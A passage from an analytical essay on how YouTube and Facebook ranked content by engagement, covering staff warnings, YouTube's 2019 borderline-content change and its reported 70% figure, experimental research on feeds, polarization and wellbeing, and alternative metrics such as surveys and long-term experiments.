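Here $P = k/N$ is the click rate, and $E[T] = \sum T_i / N$ is the average watch time per impression, counting unclicked impressions as zero. The middle step divides top and bottom by $N$, and the approximations hold because $P$ is small. If 1,000 impressions bring 20 clicks and 100 minutes of viewing, the odds are 100/980, or 0.102, while the true average is 0.100 minutes. The method overestimates watch time when clicks are common. The blogger srome simulated a click rate of one half in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, and the estimate was twice the true value, as the formula predicts.

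The invented figures below show both what the 2012 change repaired and what it left open.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Short, accurate explanation | 4% | 5 | 0.20 |
| Long conspiracy film | 2% | 40 | 0.80 |

Ranking by clicks puts the video with the misleading thumbnail first and the conspiracy film last, while ranking by expected minutes watched reverses the order. The second metric doesn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't favour falsehood as such. A long lecture on the same subject would gain just as much as the film if it kept people watching for as long.

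Covington and colleagues knew they were optimizing a substitute. They wrote that they "rarely obtain the ground truth of user satisfaction", and they trained the candidate network on viewing because ratings and survey answers were much scarcer. They also took an equal number of training examples from each user, so that a small group of very active users would not dominate. Sparing Sharing, which Facebook approved only in diluted form, had a similar aim. At YouTube, sampling users equally improved the results of live tests, so the engineers did not have to choose between limiting the influence of very active users and getting better results.

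### Satisfaction signals

YouTube says it had moved beyond watch time by then. In *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019), a spokeswoman says that a 2016 change made the recommendation system "focus on satisfaction", measured by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. This seems to conflict with the engineers' 2016 paper. Perhaps the change came after they wrote it, or satisfaction was only a small adjustment to a score still based on watch time.

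*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) gives a clearer account of the later design. The system predicts engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals of a recommendation, then combines the predictions by weighted multiplication. Facebook's formula added its terms, so enough predicted comments could make up for low values of the others. When terms are multiplied, halving a satisfaction term cuts the whole score by a fixed proportion, however long the user is likely to watch. But engineers set the weights by hand and the paper does not give them, so outsiders can't tell how much satisfaction counted.

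The predictions can conflict, because people may spend a long time on videos they would not rate highly. To handle this, the model contains several small sub-networks, called experts, and learns how much to rely on each expert for each prediction. In a live test, a version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey satisfaction by 3.07%, compared with a smaller model without experts. A model of the same size as the eight-expert version, but without experts, raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%. Since both measures rose, the test doesn't show which one YouTube would favour if a change raised satisfaction but reduced viewing.

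Zhao and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which users tend to click on whatever is at the top of the list, and a model trained on those clicks learns to put the same things there again. They added a small network to estimate how much of each click was due to position, so that the system could leave that effect out when ranking. This raised engagement by 0.24%. The change reduces the effect of position on the rankings, but the model is still trained to predict what users will choose.

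Satisfaction signals have the same limitation as watch time because both come from the people who watched. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, gave Bergen and Shaw the example of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. A viewer survey can identify a boring video or a misleading thumbnail but is unlikely to identify propaganda that its audience enjoys.

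### The billion-hour goal and the warnings from staff

While engineers refined the ranking, management set a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day. Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, embraced the goal, and the company reached it in October 2016. In August 2012 YouTube had reported a little over four billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day, so viewing had grown more than sevenfold in about four years.

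In April 2019 Bloomberg reported, based on accounts from at least 20 current and former employees, that the pursuit of engagement numbers had left YouTube executives unable or unwilling to act on internal warnings. According to Engadget's *YouTube execs reportedly shrugged off warnings about toxic videos*, scores of staff at YouTube and its parent Google had raised concerns about false and inflammatory videos, and five senior people who left within about two years said they did so because of the failure to control extreme videos.

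A privacy engineer at Google suggested to YouTube's policy chief that videos "close to the line" for removal should stay on the site but not be recommended. YouTube rejected the idea, but adopted much the same policy in January 2019. Engadget places the proposal several years before that, which would put it in about 2016 or earlier.

After the presidential election of November 2016, Wojcicki called a meeting at which an employee worried that publishers such as Breitbart and Infowars dominated the most popular election videos. Bloomberg says the meeting led to much discussion but no immediate change of policy. During 2017, YouTube began to favour established news organisations in search results and "watch next" suggestions for news. It also left some supremacist videos up but limited their recommendations, comments and sharing. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reports that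 these limits cut the videos' views by 80% on average. The privacy engineer had suggested something similar, though not only for this kind of content. By the end of 2017, the company had its own evidence that the method had a large effect.

In February 2018 a video claiming that victims of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were "crisis actors" spread on YouTube's trending page. Policy staff proposed limiting that page to vetted news sources, and management refused, according to a Bloomberg passage that Thomas quotes. The trending page is separate from personal recommendations, so the case is better evidence about how managers treated such proposals than about watch time. The following month Wojcicki announced a milder measure, which was to place short texts from sites such as Wikipedia beneath videos that disputed well-established facts. "We're really more like a library", she said,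 in remarks quoted at the start of The Star's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant* (2019). Unlike a typical library, YouTube chooses what each viewer sees next and plays its top recommendation automatically.

At least one rejected idea might not have helped. In autumn 2017 Wojcicki proposed an overhaul of YouTube to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who rejected it. Bloomberg reports that the overhaul could have inadvertently rewarded creators who thrive on outrage, such as the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones.

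A YouTube spokeswoman disputed the investigation's central claim, denying that Wojcicki was inattentive or that the company put engagement above everything else. The company told Engadget that it had spent two years working on its hardest content problems, including by changing recommendations and news, improving its detection software and increasing the number of people working on content issues across Google to 10,000. The 2017 measures support part of this reply, but they don't explain why YouTube rejected a general limit on borderline videos and later adopted one.

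Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, said in a New York Times interview quoted by Thomas that extreme content did not drive more engagement or watch time than other kinds, and that the recommendation system did not use extremity as a signal. If he was right about the average extreme video, YouTube had little commercial reason to promote such videos in general, which would count against the simplest version of the criticism.

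The average doesn't settle the matter, though, because YouTube ranks videos separately for each viewer. Most people may click away from a conspiracy film within seconds while a few watch for an hour, and a good model will learn to show it to the few. It can identify them from their past viewing, without any input labelled "extreme". YouTube published no figures by type of content that would test Mohan's claim. Bloomberg reports one internal result that points against it. In early 2018 an employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a category, and it ranked among the most popular on the site, along with music, sports and gaming. The employee's criteria for the category are not public, and high total viewing doesn't prove that each recommendation performed unusually well.

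### The borderline-content change of January 2019

On 25 January 2019 YouTube said it would begin reducing recommendations of borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules, and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were miracle cures for serious illness, claims that the earth is flat, and blatantly false accounts of the 9/11 attacks. According to MediaPost's *YouTube Tries To Reduce Spread of 'Borderline Content,' Misinformation* (2019), the announcement followed reports by BuzzFeed News and The Atlantic that recommendations could lead viewers from ordinary clips to conspiracy videos.

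The change applied to less than 1% of the videos on YouTube, and at first only to a very small set in the United States. The videos stayed on YouTube. People could still find them through search, and a channel's subscribers could still see them in their recommendations.

YouTube relied on outside evaluators, working from public guidelines, to identify these videos. Each video they assessed received up to nine opinions, and some subjects required a certified expert, such as a doctor for videos about medical treatments. YouTube trained models on the evaluators' consensus, and the models then checked hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published in December 2019.

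Reza Zadeh, whose company Matroid sells video-analysis tools, told Bergen and Shaw that software at the time could find every video about the moon landing but struggled to tell whether a video was denying it. YouTube said it used people to make these judgements but would not say how many.

The change was only a partial correction, even for the American viewers it reached first. It added an outside judgement of quality, which neither watch time nor viewer satisfaction had supplied, but it made exceptions to the ranking without changing the ranking's goal. A conspiracy film that the classifier missed could still score highly for holding its audience, and a creator could keep most of the benefit by making videos that fell just within the new limits.

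YouTube was also looking for a new goal. Bergen and Shaw reported that, as of April 2019, the company still hadn't decided how to calculate "quality watch time", a metric it had introduced within the previous two years. YouTube would not say whether it had abandoned ordinary watch time.

### What the 70% figure measures

YouTube's best-known evidence of success is that, after more than 30 changes, watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation "coming from non-subscribed recommendations in the U.S." had fallen by 70% on average. Many retellings make the claim broader than this. "Non-subscribed" means that the recommended video came from a channel the viewer did not subscribe to. According to a footnote, the figure compares the average for the 28 days from 17 September to 14 October 2019 with the level in January, when the company first acted.

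YouTube had reported an earlier figure in a different unit, saying in June 2019 that views of this content from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States. Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* later described the claim as a fall of at least 50% in watch time for racist, sexist and otherwise prejudiced content. The article changed the unit from views to watch time and the subject from borderline content and misinformation to prejudiced content.

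Even if the 70% figure is accurate, it does not measure how much people watched through subscriptions, search or links on other sites. Total viewing of these videos may have fallen by much less if committed viewers found them in these other ways. The figure also depends on how YouTube recognized borderline videos, which the footnote does not explain. Suppose that recommendations led to 100 hours of such viewing in January and the classifier recognized 80 of them. If those 80 hours fell by 70% and the other 20 did not change, the true fall would be 56%, but YouTube would still report 70%.

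YouTube also said that this content made up a fraction of 1% of what people watched in the United States, less than meditation videos. That is evidence against the idea that such videos had taken over the site, but they could still have had a large audience. If the share were a tenth of 1% worldwide, it would be a million hours out of each billion. The company's figure is also hard to reconcile with the employee's "alt-right" category, which had rivalled gaming the year before. Unless that audience had collapsed, most videos in the category must have fallen outside YouTube's definition of borderline.

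Outsiders could see the announcement, the evaluators' guidelines and their own recommendations, but they couldn't recalculate the 70% because they didn't have the list of affected videos, the classifier's error rate or the January baseline. In December 2019 YouTube was still "exploring options" for letting external researchers study its systems. Later audits tested what the site recommended after the change. For example, volunteers for Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* collected videos between July 2020 and May 2021. These audits can show that unwanted recommendations persisted, but they can't measure a fall that took place in 2019.

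A large fall is still plausible, because YouTube controlled the recommendations directly and its 2017 limits on supremacist videos had reportedly had a similar effect. If the figure is even roughly right, the company removed most of this recommended viewing within nine months of deciding to, which makes it harder to blame technical problems for its earlier refusal.

### How the delay compares with Facebook's

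If the privacy engineer made his proposal in 2016, YouTube took 25 to 36 months to adopt a general version of it, and less than 24 months to apply the method to supremacist videos. Facebook took 16 to 18 months from the November 2018 memo on outrage to its first partial correction. These intervals don't reliably show that YouTube was slower, because Facebook's starts with a measurement in a dated memo and YouTube's starts with a proposal that people described to reporters years later. Without knowing what evidence the engineer presented, we can't say that YouTube had by then detected the problem in the sense that Facebook had by late 2018.

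Both companies moved faster when a problem threatened their business. Facebook took about five months to respond when MSI reduced daily use in India. Advertisers began boycotting YouTube in March 2017 over the videos their advertisements appeared beside, and the company tightened its advertising rules the same year. It removed advertisements from videos it considered questionable, and some channels lost millions of dollars, including channels whose owners said they had done nothing wrong. Managers were evidently willing to act on uncertain judgements about content, and to upset creators, when advertisers were leaving.

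Much less documentation is public for YouTube than for Facebook. Facebook's leaked records include point values, experiment notes and a memo on Zuckerberg's decision. What is public about YouTube comes mainly from company announcements, two engineering papers and the recollections of staff, many of them unnamed. The papers explain the objective in more mathematical detail than anything Facebook published about MSI, but they contain no measurements of misinformation or extremism. No comparable internal memo shows that YouTube tested whether watch time favoured such content, or how much a correction would have reduced viewing.

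YouTube may have kept some of that evidence private, and its staff may never have collected other parts of it. Bloomberg reports that lawyers advised employees outside the moderation teams not to search for questionable videos on their own.

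## How strong is the evidence that engagement ranking caused harm?

Researchers outside the companies have since tested much of what staff suspected. Their work addresses three claims: that engagement ranking shows people more divisive or low-quality material, that this material changes their attitudes, and that using the platforms makes them less happy. These claims need different evidence, though public debate tends to treat them as one. An audit can show that a feed is full of angry posts without showing that the posts changed anyone's opinions, and if people feel better after quitting Facebook, the ranking may or may not be the reason.

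Many of the effects below are given in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people or posts vary. On a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

### What ranking puts in the feed

Twitter users could switch from the ranked feed to a reverse-chronological one, which lists the newest posts from followed accounts first, so the two were easy to compare. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 American users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that each person's ranked feed would have shown, and the researchers gathered the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets shuffled together.

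| What participants judged | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Strength of the tweet's political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
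| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the service. But participants liked the ranked tweets only slightly better overall than the ones they would have seen without ranking, and they liked the ranked political tweets less. The ranking therefore fits the definition of metric gaming for political tweets, because the metric went up while users got less of what they said they wanted, but not for the feed as a whole.

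The researchers found a similar pattern when they replaced the readers' labels with labels from GPT-4, an AI model. However, their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and ten tweets are a small part of what people scroll past. The chronological feed is also a poor approximation of Twitter without ranking, because people follow accounts that the ranked feed once showed them, and people who post learn what spreads. Some of the influence of ranking is therefore already in the comparison feed, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

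*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's chronological and algorithmic feeds in the summer of 2023, using the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would have seen in each. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from about 22% to 27%. Few people would consider this shift an improvement in quality, although the type of source doesn't establish whether a post is accurate.

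It is less clear why ranking favours hostile posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but that the most hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A ranking system might therefore spread hostility mainly by spreading political posts. That can't fully explain the earlier Twitter result, because Milli and colleagues found more anger even when they compared only political tweets. The results may disagree because the two teams worked 17 months apart or because they defined hostility differently.

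The evidence from Facebook is mixed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than those who kept the default feed. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. The default ranking therefore seems to have made the Facebook feed ruder but somewhat more reliable.

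The study's timing complicates the finding about reliability, because Facebook's emergency "break glass" measures were in force for much of the study. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) objected that Guess and colleagues did not account for these measures. According to University College Dublin, where the paper's senior author works, Facebook introduced 63 such changes from about the start of November 2020, which cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, and returned to its earlier practice in March 2021.

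Guess and colleagues compared random groups over the same weeks, so their result still holds for the feeds at the time. The objection limits how far that result applies to ordinary times, because if Facebook had temporarily cleaned up the default feed, a chronological feed would compare worse than usual. Outsiders can't easily adjust for this because the full list of measures isn't public. A leaked memo from the congressional committee that investigated the Capitol attack describes only 12 of the 63 measures, according to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*.

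A companion experiment more firmly supports the suspicions that Facebook's integrity staff had held about reshares since 2019. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), researchers removed all reshared posts from a random group's feeds for three months. Reshares had made up more than a quarter of what Facebook users saw. Without them, people saw substantially less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news, so reshares evidently carried a good deal of accurate information along with the bad.

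### Recommendations and radicalization on YouTube

Critics charged that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step towards extreme videos. Early audits tested this by having bots or volunteers click through recommendations according to a fixed rule, and found that someone who followed the recommendations blindly would get ideologically biased videos. Other researchers studied real people's browsing records over many months and found that viewing of radical videos did not, on average, increase over time or during a long session. People who watched these videos also tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web, which suggests that they already had those tastes when they came to YouTube.

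Neither method shows what a given person would have watched without the recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment designed to estimate this. The researchers picked 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, covering October 2021 to December 2022. Heavy viewers of far-right channels made up about 1% of histories, so the researchers heavily oversampled them.

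For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos, which gave the recommendation system the same information about all of them. One bot then went on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the home page. The researchers gave each video a partisan score based on its channel and calculated

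$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{user}} - y_{\text{algorithm}}$$

where $y_{\text{user}}$ is the partisanship of what the real person watched and $y_{\text{algorithm}}$ that of what a recommendation-following bot watched. If recommendations were pulling people towards the extremes, the result would be negative.

Under all three rules, the bots that relied on recommendations drifted towards milder videos than the real viewers chose, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. This is some evidence against the idea that YouTube's system learns to feed extreme videos to the few people who will watch them for hours. In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to mainstream videos. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after 30 to 40 more views, but the home page still showed a few of them after 90.

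However, calling the difference "preference" is a slight overstatement. The real viewers used YouTube with recommendations switched on, so their histories included videos the system had suggested, and months of earlier suggestions may have shaped their tastes. The experiment shows that, from a given point onwards, people went further than the recommendations would have taken them, but not how they got to that point. It also left out phones and compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

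Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the years after YouTube's 2019 changes, because nobody can rebuild the earlier system to test it. Given their result, YouTube's recommendations may never have done much to radicalize people, or they may have done so until the company corrected them. The staff warnings date from before the 2019 changes, a period that no experiment of this quality covers.

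Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed research on online misinformation and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe with strong motives to look for it. David Rothschild, who worked on the review, told Undark that people who come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare" (*Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, 2024). Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites a finding that 0.4% of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels.

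These are good reasons to doubt that innocent viewers fall down rabbit holes. They are less relevant to ordinary political hostility, which isn't rare. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues on politically interested X users, 10.6% of the posts in their feeds expressed strong partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes.

### Whether feeds change political attitudes

Most experiments on attitudes measure affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party and its supporters rather than disagreement over policy. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the other side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

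The 2020 experiments found no significant effect on polarization. When Guess and colleagues moved people to a chronological feed, they spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, but their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not measurably change. Removing reshares had no detectable effect on polarization either. Another experiment reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, according to one of the collaborators in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. The change did not affect how extreme the views of more than 23,000 participating Facebook users were or whether they believed false claims, according to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the results added to research showing "little evidence"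 that social media causes harmful polarization.

The experiments rule out a large effect that fades within weeks of a change of feed, but they might have missed a smaller one. They could detect average effects on affective polarization of roughly 0.03 SD. Affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 SD over four decades, or slightly under 0.03 SD a year, so a feed could have added a full year's worth of the national trend and the researchers might have missed it.

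The researchers also changed the feed in ways that may have cancelled out, because a chronological feed had less incivility but more political content. And because of the emergency measures, they were comparing it for much of the study with a milder version of Facebook's usual ranking.

Piccardi and colleagues made a narrower change. They used a browser extension, without the platform's help, to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. After three days with an unchanged feed, some participants spent a week with flagged posts pushed far down, which cut their exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel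 experiment, others got about 11 extra flagged posts a day, which raised their exposure by 23%.

Participants who saw fewer flagged posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate the size of the warming with about three years of the national trend, and that of the cooling with a little over three and a half. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. All the participants used X on a computer, and only people whose feeds had at least 5% political content could take part.

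The experiment is strong evidence that hostile posts make people dislike the other side more, at least briefly, which is one step in the case against engagement ranking. But it removed nearly all such posts, whereas changing the ranking goal would remove only the extra ones that the current goal brings in. The effect of engagement ranking itself is therefore probably smaller than 2 degrees over a week, though it would continue as long as people used the site.

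Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement. People who saw fewer hostile posts had 1.49 sessions a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group. That is encouraging, but a company that bases launch decisions on differences of 0.05% would want a much larger test. For example, the repost rate was 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and the sample was too small to show whether that difference was real.

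The 2026 paper by Gauthier and colleagues suggests why switching a ranking system off may reveal so little. They randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Around three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could study switches in both directions.

Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions by 0.12 SD on a combined index. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Among the people who started on the algorithm, switching it off made no measurable difference. The likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following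 them after it was switched off. If so, the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram came too late to measure the main effect, because their participants had already spent years with ranked feeds.

This explanation is persuasive but not certain, because people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently from people who don't. Even if it is right, it supports only part of the case against engagement ranking. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization in either direction. Whether a shift in opinion to the right counts as a harm depends largely on the reader's politics. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of pursuing engagement from the effects of other choices by X and its owner, Elon Musk, although an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before he bought the company.

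Researchers have also paid people to leave Facebook completely. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, which lowered an index of political polarization by 0.16 SD. But the index included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect is about half as large and no longer statistically significant. The measures of dislike for the other party did not change significantly.

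All these experiments assign feeds to individual users, so, like the platforms' own A/B tests, they don't measure any effect of ranking on politics as a whole. If parties attack each other more because attacks do well, as some told Facebook's researchers, the change reaches people on every kind of feed, including people who have never used Facebook. To measure that effect, an experiment would have to change the ranking for a whole country and compare that country with others.

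### Wellbeing

Few experiments test whether ranking affects wellbeing. Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction and found no significant effect from switching the algorithm on or off. Piccardi and colleagues found a brief effect on mood. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. When the researchers later asked about the whole week, the difference had disappeared.

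The evidence that using the platforms at all causes harm is somewhat stronger. In the 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook for four weeks reported that their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 SD. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports a similar but much larger experiment run before the 2020 election. Six weeks away improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 SD for Facebook users and 0.04 SD for Instagram users. These average gains are real but small. They also come from removing everything at once, including notifications, comparisons with other people and the time spent, so the ranking may account for much of the gain or almost none.

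Those participants were adults, while the public dispute is mostly about teenagers. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in a review for *Nature* that most of the evidence was correlational, and that young people who already had problems might use social media more, or differently. An average effect near zero could also occur alongside serious harm to a minority. The deactivation experiments can't show whether social media harms people under 18, but an exploratory analysis found the Instagram effect mainly in women under 25, which is some reason to study younger users more closely.

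### What staff could show at the time

Some of the harms that staff raised were already well established at the time. By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had linked misinformation and toxicity to reshares and angry reactions, and by April 2020 they had experimental evidence that a ranking change could reduce the spread of false content. YouTube had comparable evidence by the end of 2017 from its limits on supremacist videos.

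The larger fears were plausible but unproven. Nobody at Facebook in 2018 had shown that News Feed made Americans or Poles dislike their political opponents more, and experiments on X showing that ranked content shifted political attitudes came only years later. The claim that YouTube radicalized ordinary viewers was unproven when its staff were arguing about it, and it will probably remain unproven for the years before 2019. By 2020, experiments supported the claim that Facebook affected adult wellbeing, but they had not shown that ranking contributed to the effect. The evidence on teenagers was disputed.

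A company can reasonably move more slowly on unproven harms, because a remedy can have drawbacks of its own. Removing reshares in 2018 to reduce polarization would probably have left Facebook's users less informed about the news without measurably reducing polarization. The same reasoning doesn't justify moving slowly on false and toxic posts. Facebook already demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false, so it did not need proof of polarization to decide that its ranking should stop promoting them.

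## Could the platforms have measured something better?

By 2020 Facebook and YouTube had tried several alternatives to raw engagement and built some into their ranking systems. Staff could ask users about individual posts, compare groups of users over months instead of days, give people more control, or favour posts that opposed groups both liked. These measures captured things that clicks and comments missed, but they had drawbacks, and people could game them too.

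### Impulsive use and considered value

Engagement is an unreliable proxy for what users value if people also keep scrolling for other reasons. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) allow for this possibility in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

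Their model gives each user two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to the current post, and if the post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one. Otherwise a considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that the impulsive self may prolong the visit. The model measures the user's welfare by what the considered self gets out of the visit.

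Four numbers determine the result. Each post is worth $v$ to the considered self while it is still interested, and costs $W$, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. After each post there is a probability $q$ that the considered self wants to continue. The last number, $p$, is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self, a property the model calls "moreishness". Once the considered self has had enough, further posts bring it nothing and still cost $W$ each. The expected number of posts viewed, $T$, and the expected net value of the visit, $S$, are

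$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas the left-hand term covers the posts the user wanted and the right-hand term covers the extra ones. If the net value would be negative, the user stays away. With $v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, the model gives these results:

| Moreishness ($p$) | Posts viewed per visit | Net value of the visit |
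|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the visit by one post and makes it less valuable. If the platform had instead left $p$ at 0 and raised $q$ to 5/6 by finding posts that held the user's real interest for longer, the visit would also have lasted six posts, but its value would have risen to 6. An A/B test judged on session length would show the same 20% gain in both cases.

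Return visits are only slightly more informative. This user keeps coming back until the net value reaches zero, at $p = 5/6$, and then abruptly quits. In a real population, people with better alternatives would leave earlier, so a platform would see some decline before the rest left.

In this model, maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best result available if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. But engagement can mislead even without impulsive behaviour, for instance when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. A platform needs to find out which situation it is in, and it can't do that from session lengths alone.

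Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants only its users' welfare, so the problem can arise without greed. But their model counts only a post's value to the person viewing it, so a post that makes readers hate their neighbours counts as a gain if they are glad to have seen it.

### Surveys and predicted answers

The obvious remedy is to ask a small random sample of users about particular posts, for example whether each was worth their time. Random sampling matters because a few very active users produce much of the recorded engagement, a problem Sparing Sharing was meant to address at Facebook. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest also asking people to rate whole visits. If ratings rise with the length of the visit and then fall, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming.

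Surveys can cover only a tiny fraction of posts, so platforms train a model on the answers to predict what every user would say about every post. The prediction enters the ranking formula just as a predicted click does. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using such surveys. One reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. At that level, a post predicted to be one standard deviation better than average is, on average, 0.2 standard deviations better. Such predictions are a poor guide to any single post, but they can still improve a feed when the system applies them to thousands of posts.

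By 2020, Facebook had run a 15-day test in which it ranked political content partly by whether users were predicted to call it "worth your time". This cut views of misinformation by 12%. In 2019, the company had surveyed users in 20 countries about whether comments were high or low quality, and staff reported that models trained on the answers performed well in languages other than English. Such a signal would have been useful in the at-risk countries where Facebook's civic classifier missed many posts.

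Survey answers depend heavily on the question. Workshop participants had found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others, and that hardly anyone chooses less than a 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube dealt with the high ratings by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues note that a company's staff can also try different wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion.

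Although creators can't easily flood a random survey, they can work out which posts the prediction model scores highly. Such models rely partly on engagement data, so some of the tactics that raised engagement may also raise a post's predicted score.

Surveys about people's lives as a whole were much less useful. Facebook had told the public that it introduced its MSI ranking to improve wellbeing. In 2018 it surveyed 100,000 people to compare those who had the new ranking with a group kept off it for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. Ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations, so staff could seldom tell whether a change had helped.

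Narrower questions worked better. Meta regularly asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had come across bullying, misinformation and other specific problems in the past seven days. A 2020 experiment at Instagram found that recent product changes had made the bullying that users reported less severe but no less common. The companies could have used reports of bad experiences like these to guide feed ranking, though they probably couldn't have used wellbeing.

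### Longer experiments

Some harms to users show up in their behaviour if a company waits long enough. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured "ads blindness", a decline in people's willingness to click on search advertisements. A longer A/B test wasn't enough on its own, because seasons and other changes to the system also affect the gap between the two groups and can easily hide a small change in habits.

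So the engineers added a final period in which both groups saw the same advertisements. Any difference between the groups then had to come from what users had learned over the earlier months. To avoid waiting until the end, the engineers also compared people who had been on the new version all along with people randomly given it for a single day. Both groups saw the same thing that day but had different histories.

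People became more willing to click on advertisements after seeing better ones and less willing after seeing worse ones. Google cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about half over two years, and its engineers report that this was good for both users and the business. A short test that counted only the immediate loss of clicks would have made the cut look like a mistake.

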